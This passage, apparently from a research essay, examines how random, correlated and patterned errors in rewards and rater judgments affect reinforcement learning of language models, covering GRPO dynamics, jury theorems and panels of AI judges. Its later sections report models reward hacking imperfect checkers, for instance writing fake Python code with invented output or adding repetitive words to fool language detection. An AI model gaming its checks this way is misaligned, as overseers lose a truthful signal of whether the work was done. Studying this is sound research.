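Both are proportional to J. If two answers in eight are correct, a perfect checker gives correct answers 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. If the checker reverses 30% of its verdicts, J is 0.4 and the values shrink to 0.3 and −0.1, which still favor correct answers.

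Dividing by the standard deviation changes the gap between correct and wrong answers again, because errors also change how much the rewards vary. In this example, the gap ends up at 35% of its error-free size instead of 40%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the model's whole expected update shrinks in the same way. In a variant without the division, the update shrinks to exactly J times its error-free size.

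### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to work out how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong one, they get:

change in w per step = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

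- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear.
- If J is 0, the rewards push the model in no particular direction.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers become more common until they take over.

A learner can reverse feedback that is known to be worse than chance, but GRPO uses every reward as given. According to the equation, even when the rewards contain no errors, a model that never produces a correct answer can't improve, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

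According to the equation, training with any positive J reaches the same end point as training with perfect rewards, which is what Rad and colleagues mean by "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

That estimate is probably too low for the last stretch of training. According to the paper's analysis, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. With such rejections, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth multiplies the total number of steps by ten rather than by about three.

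The equation also describes only the average update, while each real update comes from a few answers and varies randomly around that average. As J shrinks, the average update shrinks but the random variation does not. A developer can take smaller steps or sample more answers, but keeping the same ratio of average update to random variation requires 1/J² times as many answers, the same factor as for votes and labels. At 60% accuracy, that is 25 times as many instead of five.

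Rad and colleagues tested the three outcomes by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers reversed verdicts at random, independently for each program. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

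| J | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning reversed direction at the point the equation predicted. Training with a checker only slightly worse than chance nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit caused part of this drop, because a failing model may write longer programs and the training software gives no reward to any that exceed the limit.

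At a J of 0.3, approving wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The J/σ in the equation helps explain this. When only about 13% of programs are correct, a checker that rejects 70% of the correct ones but never approves a wrong one gives few rewards, so σ is small. The gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs is then more than twice as large as with a checker that approves 70% of the wrong ones but never rejects a correct one. When most programs are correct, the equation predicts that rejecting correct ones does more harm.

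### Experiments that found small losses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. They reversed the rewards of all four answers to a random share of the questions. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the model scored about 5% before training. Its best score was 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), but training collapsed at 50%.

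Most of that improvement did not depend on knowing which answers were correct. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The model reached 70.2% before its answers grew so long that they hit the length limit. Against that baseline, correct rewards added 5.6 points and rewards with 40% of questions reversed added 1.8, so the climb from 5% to 72% makes the feedback look more informative than it was. The comparison is rough because all three scores are peaks.

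Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 programs per problem and drawing new errors each time a problem came up. They scored the model by the average share of tests its programs passed, with a small penalty for answers that contained no code block. With correct rewards, the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in training. When they reversed the rewards of whole groups, the average loss was under one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, and about two points at 30%. The peak score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

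The researchers tested the models on only 90 problems, so the small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points. Even at 50%, the model's peak score of 0.599 was above its starting score, probably in part because the researchers left the penalty for missing code intact.

Reversing the rewards for single programs did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the peak score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, a larger drop than reversing 30% of the groups caused. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar difference, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

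Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of every advantage, so the group pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction, but groups with correct rewards outweigh it. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, and the group has no effect. Reversing just one makes a correct program look like the only failure, and because the standard deviation of the rewards is then small, that program's advantage is −3.9. Groups in which every program is correct are common once the model solves most problems, which may be why errors on single programs are so harmful.

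Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on single answers would slow training but hardly affect the final result. A careless human rater who judges answers one at a time makes errors on single answers, so the low losses from reversing whole questions or groups probably understate the losses such a rater would cause.

Lv and colleagues also ran one test closer to human feedback. They trained reward models on people's comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and used versions that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate to train Qwen-2.5-7B. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 200 questions. Training with the 85% version had a net advantage of only 4% over the 75% version, but a clear advantage over the 65% version. A reward model's errors are not random, so this result doesn't test J alone.

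### Experiments that found large losses

Zhu and Kang checked a 2025 report by Shao and colleagues that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys scored within 5% of the same model trained on correct ones. The wrong keys were answers that the model itself had written and that had been marked as incorrect. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these keys and found that eight were correct, for example because a problem had several valid answers or the checker did not recognise a different way of writing the same answer.

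They removed 16.4% of the keys using stronger models and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these than when trained with correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

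Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes. In a sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, they found and corrected errors in 62%. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

Like Rad and colleagues, El Mansouri and colleagues reversed verdicts on single answers at random. They trained five small models on mathematics problems, the first two in this table on grade-school problems and the other three on harder ones.

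| Model | Correct rewards | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At a J of 0.1, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B fell to 35.0%. At a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost no accuracy, while Qwen3-4B lost more than half. The experiments used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

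### What explains the disagreement

The objection that the data were contaminated applies only to the claim about training only on wrong answer keys. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues started from correct verdicts and reversed a known share, so hidden correct labels can't explain their results. Zhu and Kang instead object to Lv and colleagues' experiment because practical checkers don't err at random. A checker with a wrong key makes the same mistake every time the question comes up, so more training on that question cannot average it out.

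A wrong key also differs from a reversed verdict in that it rejects every wrong answer except those that match it, as well as rejecting correct answers. If half the keys are wrong, J is somewhat below 0.5, whereas reversing half the verdicts brings it to 0. Zhu and Kang's model scored about 3 points lower on MATH-500 with half the keys wrong than with correct keys. Lv and colleagues reported a loss of 3.8 points with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions. The two losses are about the same size, although Lv and colleagues called their result robust and Zhu and Kang called theirs destructive.

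Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also unusually easy for the model to match, because it had produced them itself. On average, it earned 2.5 times as much reward from the wrong keys as from the correct ones, and it learned to repeat mistakes it already tended to make. A careless rater's errors would not match the model's own in this way.

The effect of reward errors also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. Its training may also be fragile in general. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training, even with correct rewards.

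Qwen models, by contrast, can improve on mathematics tests even when the reward contains no useful information. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes how training on uninformative rewards raised the share of problems that a Qwen model worked through in code from about 65% to over 90%. The model was already good at solving problems in code, and its test scores rose as it did so more often. Some of the tolerance for reward errors in the Qwen experiments may therefore come from what the model had learned before.

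A J of 0 can also make the model worse. Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answer keys, which almost no answer would match, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. The rewards had no consistent direction, but the updates still changed the model, and enough random changes can damage what it has learned.

El Mansouri and colleagues' losses are probably due in part to their training set-up, which left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. In a short test at a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-1B reached 41.8% without clipping and 48.5% with it. They did not repeat the test with correct rewards, so clipping may have helped for reasons unrelated to errors in the reward.

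They also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. Errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, so the model settles closer to where it began, however long it trains. For the variant of GRPO without the division, their derivation implies that the final odds of a correct answer are the starting odds times exp(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at 50% correct and β is 0.5, it ends at 88% with perfect rewards but at 60% with a J of 0.2.

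The penalty in their experiments was far weaker, with a β of 0.01. Even a J of 0.1 would then multiply the odds by about 22,000, so by this formula the penalty cannot explain losses of 30 points. Limited training and the random part of the updates are more likely causes.

### Eventual success and a fixed budget

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or the model is penalized for changing. Without such a penalty, any J above 0 is supposed to be enough eventually, but none of these experiments ran long enough to confirm this. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards improved the model by 8.0 points. In the same number of steps, a J of 0.7 gave 5.8 points, and a J of 0.3 gave 3.2 or 1.8. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and they leave open whether the noisy runs would have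 caught up.

Lv and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Scores had levelled off within 150 steps, and the model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions was still behind. A developer who stopped training there would get a worse model, even if it was still improving too slowly to notice.

Extra training steps are easy to add when a program checks the answers, but with human raters every new answer needs a new judgment. Suppose a developer could train a satisfactory model with 100,000 error-free judgments. With raters who are 60% accurate, the same result would take about 500,000 judgments if only the average update mattered, and 2.5 million if the random part of the update had to stay as small relative to the average. If the developer can pay for only 100,000, the model will be worse, even though J is above 0 and the errors would eventually have cancelled out.

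## Errors that raters share

When Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts on programs, they drew each error independently, so one wrong verdict didn't make another more likely. Real raters' errors are often related. If a badly worded instruction leads one person to mark polite refusals as unhelpful, it will probably lead others to do the same, and their marks will add little information to the first.

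### How many independent judgments a set is worth

The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation between errors, ρ. If two raters judge many questions and each is wrong on a share q of them, then

ρ = (share of questions that both get wrong − q²) / (q × (1 − q))

If two raters are each wrong on a share q of the questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share q², and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0. If they always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1. When each is wrong 40% of the time and ρ is 0.1, both are wrong on 18.4% of questions, compared with 16% for independent raters. When one rater is wrong, the other is wrong 46% of the time instead of 40%.

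That difference is hard to notice between two people, but it matters in a large group, where every pair of raters adds to it. With n raters, the share of wrong judgments varies from question to question with a variance of

(q × (1 − q) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent errors, and the second is the increase due to correlation. A smaller number m of independent judgments would have a variance of q(1 − q)/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judgments*:

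m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it:

| Correlation | 10 judgments | 100 judgments | 1,000 judgments | 1,000,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.1, the average of a million judgments is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Averaging removes nearly all of the independent part of the errors but none of the part that raters share.

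The ceiling applies when all raters' errors are correlated with one another. If raters share errors only within their own team, each new team adds information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each team, give about as much information as 48 independent raters. With teams of ten, the same formula gives about 526. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a large group still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between its members shrinks as the group grows.

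### Jury theorems for dependent voters

The effective number describes how much an average varies, but it does not determine how often a majority is right. Suppose a million raters are each right 60% of the time. On any question, each has a one in five chance of copying the answer from the same website, which is also right 60% of the time. When the website is right, 68% of the raters are right, and when it is wrong, only 48% are. The majority is therefore right exactly when the website is, 60% of the time. The correlation between raters is only 0.04, so the effective number is 25, but a majority of 25 independent raters would be right 85% of the time.

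Now suppose that nobody copies, but 40% of the questions are easy, with 72% of raters right, and the rest are hard, with 52% right. The average accuracy is again 60% and the correlation is again 0.04, because one rater's mistake makes it more likely that the question is hard. But here the majority of a million raters is right on practically every question. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review earlier work on this problem and conclude that no single number can summarise the effect of correlation without further assumptions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) likewise finds that no universal threshold for a group's correlation can guarantee that the jury theorem holds.

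There is, however, a guaranteed minimum. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that majority voting can work with correlated votes if the correlation is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result as a lower bound on the chance that the majority is right. For a very large group with equal accuracy p and equal correlation ρ, it becomes

P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + ρ × p × (1 − p))

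If raters are each 90% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the majority is guaranteed to be right at least 95% of the time. For raters who are 60% accurate, the guarantee is only 29%, which is useless. To guarantee 95%, their correlation would have to be no more than about 0.002. The majority's true accuracy can be much higher than the bound, as in the example with easy and hard questions. But raters who are barely better than chance have very little protection against shared errors, because a small shared influence can turn a slight majority for the right answer into a majority for the wrong one.

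Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never confer. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The observer will expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too, since ten mistakes suggest that the evidence is misleading. The votes are independent only *given the evidence*, so the first ten would not help predict the eleventh if the observer already knew what the jurors saw. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, so if the evidence misleads in one trial in ten, even a very large jury will be wrong in about one trial in ten.

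The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that follows from this. Independence is plausible only if we consider raters' accuracy given everything that influences them jointly, such as their evidence, concepts and working conditions. But then raters will be worse than chance in some circumstances, even if they are better than chance overall. A theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for this, provided that accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by the same amount. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the right answer (plus half of any cases in which they favour neither answer).

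The website example breaks their condition, because accuracy is 48% on four questions in ten and never 52%. Adding raters therefore eventually makes the majority less accurate. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 51 raters, about 64% with 1,001, and only 60% with a million. Smaller groups do better because chance sometimes gives the right answer a majority even when the website is wrong. Kaniovski (2008) proved that under other patterns of correlation, adding voters lowers accuracy up to a certain group size and raises it beyond that.

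### Why people make the same mistakes

A person who answers the same question repeatedly tends to repeat their errors. In Yu and colleagues' study, online workers gave the same mark twice to 76.3% of the robot clips. If their marks were right 70% of the time, the correlation between a worker's two errors was about 0.44, and any number of repeats from one worker would be worth at most 2.3 independent judgments. At 80% accuracy, the limit would be 3.9. Asking a second person would help, except on clips that mislead nearly everyone.

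Different people can also hold the same misconception. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses three sets of reasoning questions, each answered by 100 people, and estimates that ten people's answers are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent answers. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, so even an unlimited number of people would be equivalent to only about 6 to 12 independent ones. The estimate treats people as interchangeable. It also counts the majority answer as correct, so a misconception shared by most of the 100 people would not count as an error.

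Finally, working conditions could cause shared errors even among raters who have nothing else in common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stress and distressing material could change what raters reward, and suggest that strained raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters at one company often have the same workload, schedule and material, so their judgments could shift in the same direction.

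Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strain makes raters more likely to favour comforting answers. Their paper includes a plan for testing this but no measurements of raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts, and the paper reports that nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters of language models. One calculation shows why adding raters may not help. If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes those 15 percentage points more likely to favour a comforting answer, the overall vote shifts by 3 percentage points, however many raters there are and whether or not their errors are correlated.

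Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured the effect of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

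These comparisons show that wording affects individuals, but not that it affects them all in the same direction. If a phrase makes some people stricter and others more lenient, the effect will largely average out. But if it makes nearly everyone more lenient, they share the error, and hiring more people to answer the same wording won't reduce it. A developer can reduce it by asking the question in several wordings.

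### Panels of AI judges

Many developers use language models as judges in place of people, and some combine several models, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The nine votes therefore gave about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and by the formula, adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

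Kohli also simulated models that had the same error rates but voted independently, allowing for differences in question difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the panel's best member alone. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need an answer key to know which model was best.

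All nine models agreed on 319 of the questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most strongly correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli tried weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, and also tried estimating each model's error pattern from the votes. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

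Some of these "errors" may reflect a different reading of the task. The right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, and when all nine models disagreed with it, they most often labeled something a contradiction when the majority did not. But this can't explain the whole result, because on a test of preferences between answers, which had a fixed answer key, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

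More accurate models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

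Programs that check answers also make correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though the question's difficulty may explain some of this. By the formula, averaging the eight verdicts would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.7 verdicts with independent errors.

### When there is no settled preference

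According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require a correct answer that does not depend on who votes or how. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many questions put to raters have no such answer, because people often have no preference until someone asks for one. They cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

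They found similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges that one person had rated, 20% received scores at least 15 points apart.

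The researchers classified 44 of these inconsistent pairs, in which the two exchanges were identical. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In four cases the rater seemed to have misunderstood or misread something, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view. The classification depends on the researchers' interpretation, since the ratings alone do not show what a person was thinking.

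Some would reply that a better statistical model can handle these problems by estimating how reliable each rater is and how much opinions vary on each question. If someone chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, the model can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable for preferences formed on the spot, but they object that a person with no preference, a person with a weak one and a person who misread the question need different treatment, and that a model with one kind of noise would not distinguish between them.

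They also report that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show which verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

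Collecting more labels can compensate for raters who have no preference and answer at random. If 30% of raters do this and the other 70% choose answer A four times out of five, A still gets 71% of the votes. The developer needs about twice as many labels, but the ranking of the answers does not change.

Averaging many people's answers works less well if those without a preference all respond to the same cue. Suppose 30% of people have no preference and always pick the confident answer, while the rest favour the careful answer by 60% to 40%. The careful answer then gets only 42% of the votes. A statistical model could correct for this if the data included the same comparison with the cue removed, or the same people's answers on several occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets rarely include such repeats. Using a richer model therefore also requires collecting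 the data differently, because the model can't recover a distinction that the labels don't contain.

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Each can be consistent, so asking the same person again would not reveal the difference.

When raters have different preferences, averaging their votes measures the make-up of the group. If 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, a Bradley–Terry reward model will score short answers 0.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if every rater slightly preferred short answers and sometimes voted the other way. Training will push the language model towards short answers for all users, including those who wanted long ones. More votes from the same population make the 60% estimate more precise. But if the developer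 recruits from a population where only 45% prefer short answers, the learned preference reverses, although nobody in either group has made a mistake. If the developer collected several labels from each rater and recorded who gave them, they could find the two groups and train the model to adapt to the user.

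## Errors tied to a kind of question or answer

When groups of raters want different things, a developer who knows who cast each vote can find those groups. A mistake that most raters make is harder to find, because their votes look like votes for a correct answer. The argument's fourth premise was that such mistakes do not cluster on a recognisable kind of question or answer.

### The error that averaging cannot remove

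Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users find an answer helpful. The true share is 50%, and the developer estimates it by asking n people. On average over many such surveys,

squared error = bias² + variance / n

Bias is the gap between the average judgment and the truth. Variance measures how much individual judgments scatter around that average. Asking more people reduces the error from variance but not the bias.

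A single yes-or-no judgment has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points here, so the average of 100 unbiased judgments is typically off by 5 points. If a leading question makes people 5 points more likely to say yes, the typical error is about 7 points with 100 judgments, just over 5 with 10,000, and still 5 with a million. The average is therefore never more accurate than that of 100 answers to a neutral question, however many people respond. A bias of 10 points lowers this limit to 25 neutral answers, and a bias of 1 point raises it to 2,500.

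A bias doesn't change a ranking if it affects every answer equally. A rater who adds ten points to every score still puts the answers in the right order. The harmful biases favour one kind of answer over another, such as long answers over short ones.

### A good average with one bad group

Suppose raters are 80% accurate on nine tenths of the questions and 30% accurate on the rest, perhaps because those questions involve a popular misconception. Their average accuracy is 75%, which would probably satisfy a developer who checked a sample of their judgments. If errors are independent within each group, a majority vote has the following accuracy:

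| Judgments per question | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 83% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% | 90% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 90% |

The extra feedback raises overall accuracy from 75% to 90%, which hides a drop from 30% to almost zero on the misleading questions. The learner also becomes confident in its wrong answers. If it assumes that every judgment is 75% accurate, an 8-to-3 majority for a wrong answer gives it 99.6% confidence in that answer.

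A model that gets one label per question can go wrong in the same way, but only if it can distinguish the misleading questions from the rest. Suppose the robot that uses the number of checks a machine part passes to decide whether to keep it learns from raters who are 80% accurate on steel parts but, because they have the wrong checklist for brass, only 30% accurate on brass ones. Suppose also that, for every total number of checks passed, a tenth of the parts are brass. A learner that sees only the totals gets labels that are 75% accurate for every total. With enough labels, it finds the right rule and sorts even the brass parts correctly. A learner that also sees the material can fit the labels better by reversing the rule for brass, and it then gets every brass part wrong.

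A more capable model may therefore learn more of its raters' mistakes, because it can recognise more kinds of question.

### Patterned errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what language models learn from errors like these. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions, a program checked them, and a variant of GRPO updated the model based on the program's verdicts. The researchers made the program err by a fixed rule and measured the model's true accuracy against the correct answers.

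The random errors depended only on whether an answer was correct, while the patterned errors depended on something else in the answer, such as a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the rate of patterned errors can change during training.

The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, the two models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly.

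| The checker's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves any answer within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
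| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Random errors and wrongly rejected patterns caused a *delay*, in which accuracy rose more slowly towards a similar level, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short of it when training with random rejections ended. Approving near misses or the word "Certainly" led to a *plateau*, in which accuracy stopped rising well below that level. Approving "python" led to a *collapse*.

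Qwen's plateaus may be worse than they look. Without any training, it answered 53.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers made its choice of words less random. Much of its rise from 20.6% to the sixties could therefore come from less random word choice rather than better arithmetic.

The same patterns of delay, plateau and collapse appeared when the researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and again with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, so the results are unlikely to be accidents of one run or of small models.

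### Why wrong approvals did more damage

The models began to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word "python" to their usual answers. Suppose one of four answers does this and the other three use ordinary reasoning, but only one of those three is correct. The checker approves the fake code and the correct answer, so fake code is rewarded every time and ordinary reasoning one time in three. Training therefore makes fake code more common. Once all four answers contain it, they get the same reward, so training can no longer move the model back to ordinary reasoning.

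In the "Certainly" case, the models mostly kept their ordinary reasoning and put the word in front of it. The checker ended up approving nearly everything here too, but the models kept the arithmetic they had learned by then. When the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every answer by about step 50.

If a checker's only errors are rejections of correct answers, a model can't earn rewards for wrong ones. It has to answer correctly and avoid whatever triggers the rejections. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English. The checker rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software.

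This is only partly reassuring about human raters. A model can change its answers but not the questions, so if raters reject every answer on some topic, it gets no useful feedback there. The rejected pattern may also be something that people want. Answering in Chinese didn't reduce arithmetic accuracy, but an English-speaking user would want answers in English. And when raters compare two answers, wrongly rejecting one means wrongly approving the other, so preference labels can't contain only wrong rejections, the milder kind of error.

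### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

Some of the most damaging rules caused few errors at the start. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. This halved the range of wrong answers it approved, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo. When the checker accepts near misses on both sides, a model still does best by aiming for the correct number. When it accepts near misses only above that number, a model does better by aiming too high.

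To see what makes a pattern dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo separately with 51 different three-word phrases, each of which guaranteed approval. They measured two things before training. One was how often the phrase appeared. The other was its *conditional advantage*: the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have received from an error-free checker. It is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than other answers to the same question. Four of the phrases illustrate the results:

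| Approved phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with correct work spread and caused a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common, but rare ones tended to disappear because the model learned to solve the sums before the habit spread. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions over and over instead of answering.

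Youden's index (J) would not have predicted this. At the start of training, a checker that approves "reason step by" has a J of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for one that approves half of all wrong answers at random. Yet OLMo reached 2% accuracy with the first checker and 87% with the second. The index measures the checker's errors on the model's current answers, and training changes those answers.

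The same rule can also affect two models differently. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote the word "python", so approving that word did no harm. But the model collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, unless it accepted only those within 0.01% of the correct number.

Human biases usually apply only some of the time, which could make them less dangerous. When the checker approved wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but later partly recovered. At 50%, the models did not learn to use "python" to win approval, and training was only slightly slower than with an error-free checker. This is probably because, as the models improved, ordinary reasoning came to earn approval more often than a trick that worked half the time.

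Using a perfect checker on one step in ten also helped, turning most plateaus into delays. With "python", this only slowed the collapse, and the researchers had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent it. The models usually kept the approved habit but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Those errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. These errors, like those from a wrong answer key, are the same every time.

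Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing a different set with about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang then graded both versions' answers to 292 new problems with the larger kind of test set.

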